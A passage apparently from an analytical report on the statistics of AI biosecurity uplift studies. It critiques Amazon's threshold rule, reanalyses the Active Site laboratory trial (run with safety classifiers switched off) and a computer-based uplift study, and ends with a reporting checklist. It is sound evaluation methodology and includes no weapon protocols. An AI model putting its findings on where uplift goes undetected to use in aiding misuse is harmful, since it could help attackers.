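Only the radiological plans met every criterion. For chemical weapons, the model improved the operational side of existing plans by an amount close to the threshold, but it did not improve the science. In at least one domain, the generative and revisionist results were both significant but in opposite directions.

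The rule's correction and its 10% minimum both raise the chance of a miss by making a real improvement harder to detect. Requiring both comparisons to pass also means the rule will always miss some dangers. A model that greatly improves existing plans but is no better than the internet for writing new ones cannot meet the rule, although an attacker needs only one way to benefit. According to the paper, the two kinds of uplift are fundamentally different, and measuring only one could mislead. That is a good reason to measure both, but it doesn't justify ignoring uplift that appears in only one.

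The criterion based on past attacks adds more misses. Amazon took the lower of the two expert panels' average estimates. For mass casualties from biological plans, the operational panel's average was 19.6% and the technical panel's was 2.6%, so the result fell below the 4% threshold. Using the lower figure is defensible, since an attack fails if either its science or its logistics fails.

The thresholds for delivery are harder to defend. They equal the share of known plots in which attackers used a weapon, so they are highest for the types of weapon with which attackers have most often succeeded. An estimated 23% chance of delivery exceeds the threshold for radiological weapons but would fall far short of the threshold for chemical weapons. The radiological threshold is also based on only three successes in 42 plots.

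Other parts of the analysis make false alarms more likely. An improvement on any single measure counted as material uplift, so a useless model had up to 29 chances to appear to provide it. The extra hours that people spent on revised plans, noted earlier, also make false alarms more likely. The criteria for expert-level plans and scientific instruction had little effect either way, because all four kinds of weapon met them.

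Amazon treated results just below its thresholds as possible signs of risk. It says it added protections where results met or approached the thresholds, and it recommended investigating the improvement in chemical plans. A developer that used the same rule without following up on such results would miss more real uplift.

### Requiring a minimum gain

Requiring a minimum gain as well as statistical significance screens out improvements that are significant in a large trial but too small to matter. However, if the true gain is exactly at the minimum, power is only about 50%, however many people take part. This is because the minimum applies to the estimate, which varies by chance around the true value. If the minimum and the true gain are both 10% of the scale, about half of all trials will estimate the gain at less than 10%. A larger trial brings the estimates closer to 10%, but half of them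 still fall below it. If two independent comparisons must both pass, each with a true gain at the minimum, power is about 25%.

The next table shows how often the estimates reach the 10% minimum, whether or not they are statistically significant. The figures are based on an assumed standard deviation in scores of 20% of the scale.

| True gain, as a share of the scale | One comparison: 50, 200 or 800 people per group | Two independent comparisons: 50, 200 or 800 people per group |
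|---|---|---|
| 8% | 31%, 16%, 2% | 10%, 3%, below 0.1% |
| 10% | 50%, 50%, 50% | 25%, 25%, 25% |
| 12% | 69%, 84%, 98% | 48%, 71%, 96% |
| 15% | 89%, 99%, over 99.9% | 80%, 99%, over 99.9% |

With 50 people per group and two comparisons, the trial has the usual 80% power only if the true gain is at least about 15%. The 10% figure is therefore not the size of improvement the trial was designed to detect.

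Amazon's two comparisons were not quite independent, because both used the first-day plans of the people who later revised them. If people's scores on the two days had a correlation of 0.5, the chance that both estimates reach the minimum when the true gain is 10% would be about 28% instead of 25%.

Some drug researchers defend this property. Roychoudhury, Scheuer and Neuenschwander (2019), in *Beyond p-values*, recommend requiring both significance and a minimum estimated effect in mid-stage drug trials. They argue that 50% power at the minimum is correct, because a drug whose true effect equals the minimum gives no reason to favour going ahead or stopping. A team that wants more power for drugs that exceed the minimum can enlarge the trial. In a lung cancer trial they describe, success required an estimated cut of at least 30% in the rate of progression or death. The trial had a 74% chance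 of success if the true cut was 40% and a 92% chance if it was 50%.

It is a mistake to set the minimum estimate equal to the effect that a standard trial is designed to detect. In one example, doing so lowers the power at that effect from 80% to 50%.

Their defence applies to uplift studies if the minimum is set at U\*, the uplift at which safeguards only break even, because missing an uplift of that size does no net damage. Missing larger uplifts does cause damage, and small trials still often miss them. The defence also covers only the minimum estimate, not a strict correction or a second comparison added to it. Amazon did not derive its 10% figure from the harm that a 10% improvement would do.

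Vach and Gladstone (2013), in *A framework to assess the impact of applying formal criteria*, are more sceptical of minimum gains. In a drug trial with 90% power, they find that a significant result seldom comes from a treatment whose effect is too small to matter, so also requiring a minimum gain prevents few mistakes. The requirement also leads researchers to reject more treatments that work. They weigh the two errors and conclude that such criteria often do "more harm than good".

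### Fixing the analysis before the data

The simplest remedy is to name one primary outcome, as *Statistical Gems and Cautions From the Statistical Advisory Board* recommends for clinical trials. According to the FDA's guidance, a single outcome chosen in advance creates no multiple-testing problem, and exploratory outcomes need no correction as long as nobody bases a conclusion on them. For an uplift study, the primary outcome could be a total score or the share of people who complete the whole task.

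A team that worries about one crucial stage can give it part of α, since a Bonferroni correction doesn't have to divide α equally. In the example with 25 people per arm, the team could test the total score at 4% and the crucial stage at 1%. This would raise the power to detect a large effect at the crucial stage alone from 21% to at least 69%, while lowering the power to detect help spread over five tasks only from 69% to 65%. It works only if the team names the right stage beforehand.

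Less strict corrections help when a team needs many outcomes, but not always as much as their reputation suggests. The Holm procedure, like Bonferroni, compares the smallest p-value with α divided by the number of tests, and it relaxes the threshold only if that test passes. A developer who would act on any single significant result is therefore no more likely to act under Holm than under Bonferroni. The Hochberg procedure starts by comparing the largest p-value with α itself. If five tests all give p-values of 4%, all five are significant at 5% under Hochberg, but none is under Bonferroni. However, Hochberg can exceed the intended false-alarm rate when outcomes are correlated in certain ways.

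The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the significant results, and allows a higher chance of at least one false alarm. If ten of 50 tests had p-values just under 1%, all ten would count as significant under this procedure at a 5% limit, but none would under Bonferroni. *Personality pairing improves human-AI collaboration* (2025), an experiment with 25 comparisons for each outcome, chose this method because Bonferroni would have materially raised the risk of false negatives.

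Simulations suggest that using a less strict correction for multiple comparisons than Bonferroni raises power modestly. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) compares corrections in small evaluations of AI systems. For yes-or-no outcomes, average power was 21.0% with Bonferroni, 21.9% with Holm, 22.0% with Hochberg and 26.0% with Benjamini–Hochberg. The chance of any false alarm under Bonferroni was 0.2% at the smallest sample size, 15, and 3.8% at 1,000, so the correction was much stricter than necessary in the smallest samples, where power was lowest.

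*Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner* (2026) defends the Bonferroni correction for company experiments on product changes. It argues that a team gains more by keeping its list of success measures short than by abandoning the correction, and that Bonferroni makes it easy to compute valid confidence intervals for every measure. In its data, companies launched 23.1% of changes under Bonferroni and about 4.5 percentage points more under Holm and a related method, but the increase appeared only when the team had restricted the list and followed a suitable decision rule.

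Whatever correction a team uses, it can publish the raw and corrected p-values side by side, as the personality experiment did. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends this for uplift studies, along with lenient corrections, effect sizes and confidence intervals, because strict corrections "can hide real risks". Readers who weigh false positives and false negatives differently can reach different conclusions. The team must still say beforehand which p-value it will use for its decision, or a developer could choose whichever p-value suited it after seeing the results.

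None of these steps gives the miss rate of a rule with several parts. To estimate it, a team has to simulate the whole procedure, from scoring to the final decision, not only the statistical test. The simulations should cover a model that gives no uplift, one that helps at every stage, one that helps at only one stage, and one whose uplift appears only in revised plans.

A rough calculation for one measure illustrates what such a simulation could show. It uses the sizes of Amazon's biological groups, the assumptions about scores above, and a correction for an assumed 50 one-sided tests.

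| Rule | Chance of flagging a true gain of 10% of the scale | Chance of flagging a useless model |
|---|---|---|
| New plans only, significant at 5% | 88% | 5% |
| New plans only, significant after correction | 39% | 0.1% |
| New plans only, significant at 5% and estimated gain of at least 10% | 50% | 0.2% |
| New and revised plans, both significant at 5% | 84% | 0.5% |
| New and revised plans, both significant after correction, both estimated gains at least 10% | 23% | below 0.01% |

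The last rule resembles Amazon's. With many measures, a dangerous model has more chances to meet the rule, so the study's overall miss rate could be well below 77%. But the correction adds almost no protection here, because the other two requirements already make false alarms very rare. Dropping both the correction and the minimum gain would raise the chance of detection on one measure to 84%, and the chance of a false alarm across 29 measures would be at most about 16%.

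Even that rule would usually miss a model that helps only with revision. The team could instead name one primary measure and count uplift in either comparison, testing each at 2.5%. This would detect a 10% gain about 80% of the time if the model helped only with new plans, and about 92% of the time if it helped only with revision. The chance of a false positive would be at most 5%, and the study would need no more participants than Amazon had.

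## Reading a result of no significant uplift

Most people who rely on an uplift study see only its headline result. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports the largest public laboratory trial of novices, which the research organisation Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. Its headline result was that AI models made no significant difference. The published figures are detailed enough to work out which sizes of uplift the trial excludes.

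### The Active Site trial

The 153 participants had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They worked in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. Nobody taught the participants laboratory methods or told them which materials to use.

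Participants used harmless materials to attempt five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was success in all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA (molecular cloning) and producing a harmless virus. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group had made them. Four members of the internet group admitted occasional AI use, but excluding them did not change any conclusion.

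The researchers planned for a one-sided α of 5% and 90% power, so they accepted a 10% chance of missing the effect they expected. They assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, so they needed about 75 people per arm. Specialists and superforecasters in a companion survey predicted 12% and 27%. Five people in the internet group (6.6%) and four in the AI group (5.2%) actually succeeded (p = 0.76).

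| Outcome | Assumed success, internet and AI | Observed success, internet and AI | Uplift ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growing cells | 53% and 58% | 55% and 69% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Assembling DNA | 58.5% and 85.5% | 18% and 16% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Producing virus | 42% and 63% | 12% and 18% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| All three core tasks | 18.8% and 40.4% | 6.6% and 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
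| Measuring RNA (not a core task) | – | 7% and 10% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |

The assumption about growing cells was nearly right for the internet group. The plan was wrong mainly about the other two core tasks, which were much harder than pilot tests had suggested. The researchers had expected AI to help most with assembling DNA, but the models often gave participants wrong sequences and reagents.

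Because so few people succeeded, the trial could detect only a very large relative improvement. With five successes in the internet group, the AI group would have needed 13 successes, about 2.6 times the internet group's rate, for a significant result. The planned uplift ratio was 2.15. To detect that ratio with 90% power from a 6.6% baseline, the trial would have needed about 274 people per arm.

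### Which uplifts the result excludes

The 95% interval for the main outcome runs up to a ratio of 2.62. The one-sided 95% upper bound used to test the reversed null is about 2.3. Both bounds exclude a 2.8-fold uplift in completing the core tasks, but not a doubling.

The answer changes if uplift means a gap in percentage points. The interval for the gap runs from 9.9 points in the internet group's favour to 6.9 points in the AI group's favour. This excludes the planned gap of 21.6 points and the forecast gap of 15, even though the corresponding ratios, 2.15 and 2.25, remain possible. The baseline is so low that doubling it would add only about seven successes per hundred people.

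According to the paper's summary, the models "did not substantially increase" completion of complex procedures. That wording is fair if a substantial increase means 15 more capable people in every hundred, but too strong if doubling a small number of capable people would also be substantial, as it could be when one success might start an epidemic. Righetti writes in the METR post that the result led several people to lower their risk estimates somewhat, which was reasonable for anyone who had expected a 15-point gap.

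The upper limit of 2.62 also depends on very few people. In the RNA task, the internet group again had five successes, but the AI group had eight. That difference was not significant either (p = 0.29), yet the upper limit of its interval was 4.43. Four more successes in the AI group on the main outcome would have produced the same interval, and the result would still have been reported as "no significant difference".

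### The cell-culture result

In the AI group, 68.8% of people succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group. Among everyone randomised, the p-value was 0.059, just above the 0.05 threshold. Among the 64 people in each group who attended nearly all the sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, and the p-value was 0.025.

A reader could report the first figure as no uplift and the second as uplift, although the estimated ratios, 1.25 and 1.28, are almost identical. The comparison of everyone randomised was the main analysis because it preserves the balance that random assignment creates. People who drop out may differ from those who stay, and access to AI could affect who drops out. Here almost equal numbers left each group, which makes serious bias less likely. The comparison of those who stayed is also somewhat relevant, because a determined attacker would be less likely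 to give up than a paid volunteer.

The researchers tested four individual tasks as secondary outcomes without correcting for multiple tests, arguing that each task reflects a distinct skill and that a correction would be too conservative. With a Bonferroni correction for four tests, neither p-value would be significant. But the AI group also did better on other measures. Its members succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner on average, and for 21 of the 22 procedural steps that the researchers tracked across four tasks, more people in the AI group reached the step. The steps are not independent evidence, since someone who fails early misses every later step too. Together, these results make it more likely than not that AI gave some help with laboratory work.

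The cell-culture interval excludes a doubling of the success rate, but no result could have shown one. If 55.3% of people succeed without AI, the success rate would be only 1.81 times as high if everyone succeeded with it.

### Power calculated after a trial

The trial's recalculated power was 36% for detecting a doubling of the odds of success (successes divided by failures) and 73% for a tripling. From a 6.6% baseline, those increases correspond to uplift ratios of about 1.9 and 2.7. The calculation seems to assume a less strict test than the exact test the trial used, which gives power of about 24% and 59%. The trial was therefore likely to miss an uplift of 1.9 and could easily have missed one of 2.7.

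These figures are informative because the effects, a doubling and a tripling, do not depend on how the AI group performed. Some researchers instead calculate power for the effect they observed, which is the practice that Hoenig and Heisey called fundamentally flawed. For a one-sided test at 5%, if the observed gap is z standard errors, this "observed power" is

Φ(z − 1.645)

where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x. The p-value is 1 − Φ(z). Both depend only on z, so anyone who knows the p-value can work out the observed power without any other information.

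| p-value | Observed power |
|---|---|
| 0.025 | 62% |
| 0.05 | 50% |
| 0.059 | 47% |
| 0.19 | 22% |
| 0.76 | 1% |

Every non-significant result has an observed power below 50%, so a low figure is no help in explaining why a trial found no effect. Observed power can also mislead readers who take high power as a sign that a negative result is trustworthy. The result with a p-value of 0.059 has much higher observed power than the one with 0.76, so these readers would find the first result more reassuring, although it is stronger evidence of uplift.

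Power to detect a stated effect is most useful for planning a trial. Once the data are in, the upper confidence bound is a better guide to how large the uplift could be.

### The pooled estimate

After the trial, the researchers fitted a Bayesian model that pooled results from all five tasks and allowed for differences in participants' skill. For the core tasks it estimated an uplift of 1.32, with a 95% probability that the true value lies between 0.69 and 2.35. For a typical new laboratory task of the same kind, it estimated 1.42, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

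The model's upper limit of 2.62 matches that of the main outcome by coincidence. The main outcome's limit comes from nine successes in the full core sequence, while the model's limit concerns a single hypothetical task and uses everyone's results on five tasks. The model gains precision by assuming that uplift on one task helps predict uplift on another. The researchers chose it after seeing the data, by checking which of four models best predicted results left out of the fitting. The other models gave similar pooled estimates, so the result is less likely to be due to this choice.

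The pooled estimate is more useful than the p-value of 0.76. It gives a 78% probability of at least some uplift in the core tasks, and the published range implies a roughly 7% probability that AI at least doubles success in them.

A simpler calculation using only the main outcome gives a similar sense of the evidence. A result of four successes against five is about 2.5 times as likely if the models give no uplift as if they double the success rate. Someone who began with a 10% probability of a doubling and 90% of no uplift should end with about 4% on a doubling. In the earlier invented example, where a miss is thirty times as bad as a false alarm, filters are worthwhile if the probability of a doubling is above about 3%, so such a developer should be less worried after the trial but should still keep its filters on.

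### From a laboratory task to real misuse

Ruling out a 2.8-fold uplift on these tasks does not rule out the same uplift in carrying out an attack. The participants had a working laboratory and a stock of materials, which an attacker would have to obtain. They also did the tasks separately, without combining them into a full project. If AI raised the chance of success 1.5-fold at each of two stages outside the trial, and 1.3-fold in the laboratory, the overall uplift would be about 2.9-fold, assuming the stages are independent.

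The ratio also depends on how hard the task is. Suppose people's skill follows a bell curve and AI raises everyone's performance by half a standard deviation. On a task that 50% of people could do without AI, 69% would succeed with it, a ratio of 1.4. On a task that only 1% could do without AI, 3.4% would succeed with it, a ratio of 3.4. A substitute task that is easier than the real one can therefore show a much smaller ratio for the same help.

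The participants may also have used the models badly. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a model can often diagnose a laboratory problem from a photograph. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. People who used the models more were not significantly more successful at growing cells, so more use alone might not have helped. An attacker could have more than eight weeks, or a newer model. Participants got access to OpenAI's GPT-5 only in the trial's last weeks, and developers have released several generations of models since.

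Other differences could make the trial overstate the danger. Every participant received four hours of training in using AI models, and an attacker who uses a hosted model has to get past its filters. According to the METR post, nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate real effects. To apply the 2.62 limit to real attacks, a developer therefore needs a separate argument about how effects in the trial relate to effects in real attacks.

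### A fourfold gain at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect with some of the same models. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The lower end of that interval is just above the upper end of the interval for Active Site's main outcome.

Both results can be right because the two studies measured different things. In the computer-based study, participants answered biology questions and did design and coding tasks, spending up to 13 hours on the longest. The models often scored higher alone than novices using them, so a participant could gain a great deal by copying an answer. Participants in the laboratory study still had to keep cells alive by hand. Accuracy also measures the share of answers that were correct rather than how many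 people became capable of something.

The fourfold figure has its own weaknesses. Ten people without science backgrounds did the written and multiple-choice tasks, which made up six of the eight task sets. Each alternated between working with and without AI, which controls for differences in ability, but ten people are a small sample of novices however many questions they answer. Participants knew when they had AI, and some had experience evaluating language models. Another 47 people, who had technical backgrounds, did the coding and long design tasks, usually one each. For one of those task sets, the researchers gave participants the key scientific paper, which probably reduced how much AI could help.

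A review of the field, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), compares the two studies and suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for laboratory work. It adds that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than complete novices, because they can ask better questions and judge the answers. The Active Site researchers found no evidence that prior experience changed AI's effect on participants' performance at growing cells, but most participants had very little experience. For biological weapons, Amazon's *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* required participants to have taken at least one college-level course in a relevant subject and excluded anyone who had completed a degree in one.

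A developer that relied only on the laboratory trial could miss uplift in planning and design. If it relied only on the computer study, it could overestimate how many people could finish the laboratory work.

### A comparison with other models only

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes the first open-weight model from the AI company Reflection. To assess the risk from biological weapons, Reflection compared Beam's scores on automated tests with those of 12 other open models, including Kimi K3. On 200 questions about molecular biology, Beam scored 48.5% and Kimi K3 59.3%. Reflection rated Beam's risk as "Limited", partly because it judged that the model would not materially expand the threat relative to comparable open-weight models.

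This kind of comparison can't show whether Beam gives uplift over the internet. If all 13 models tripled people's success, none would stand out, and only a trial with an internet-only group could show the increase. Reflection acknowledges that the molecular biology scores do not establish whether a model improves a user's performance in experiments.

The scores are more relevant to the narrower question of how much Beam adds to what attackers can already get from other published models. But they still measure how well the models answer questions rather than how much each one helps a person.

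### A checklist for reports of uplift studies

A reader can judge a claim of no significant uplift from seven pieces of information. The table lists them alongside what the Active Site paper reports and what the summary checklist in *STREAM (ChemBio)* covers.

| What a report should give | Active Site trial | STREAM's summary checklist |
|---|---|---|
| The decision that depends on the result | General evidence for policy, with no release decision attached | Overall conclusions about risk, and the time allowed for interpreting results before release |
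| U\*, the smallest uplift of concern | An expected effect, but no smallest uplift of concern | Results that would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability |
| Both error rates | α of 5%, one-sided, and β of 10% | No entry |
| Reasons for those rates | A reason for the one-sided test, but not for the 5% or the 10% | No entry |
| Assumed and observed success rates | Both | Observed human performance, but not the assumptions used in planning |
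| An upper bound on uplift | 2.62 for the main outcome | Measures of uncertainty |
| The default if the result is inconclusive | None | Conditions that would falsify the conclusions, but no default action |

STREAM's gaps are partly due to its purpose. Its checklist covers benchmark tests, in which a model answers questions without human participants, and a separate appendix gives preliminary guidance on human uplift studies. The standard is meant for assessing how clearly a developer reports a test, not how good the test is, so a developer could meet every requirement with a trial too small to reliably detect uplift.

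Beyond the seven items, STREAM asks a report to name the exact model version, say which safeguards were active and describe how the testers got the best performance from the model. The report should also mention notable disagreements about what the results mean and say whether the developer registered its falsification conditions in advance. These all apply equally to uplift studies. If some details could help an attacker, STREAM recommends that developers give them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publish a statement from it. An uplift team could do the same with its task descriptions and still publish its error rates and upper bound, which would not help an attacker.

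It is most useful to compare the upper bound with U\* first, because this shows whether the trial excludes dangerous uplift. If U\* is 2.8, the Active Site trial excludes it in the core tasks for the models tested. If U\* is 2, the trial is inconclusive and the default should apply. When a report gives no upper bound but gives the number of successes and participants in each group, a reader can calculate the bound with the formula for the reversed null. When a report gives only a p-value above 5%, the result should not count as evidence that the model is safe.
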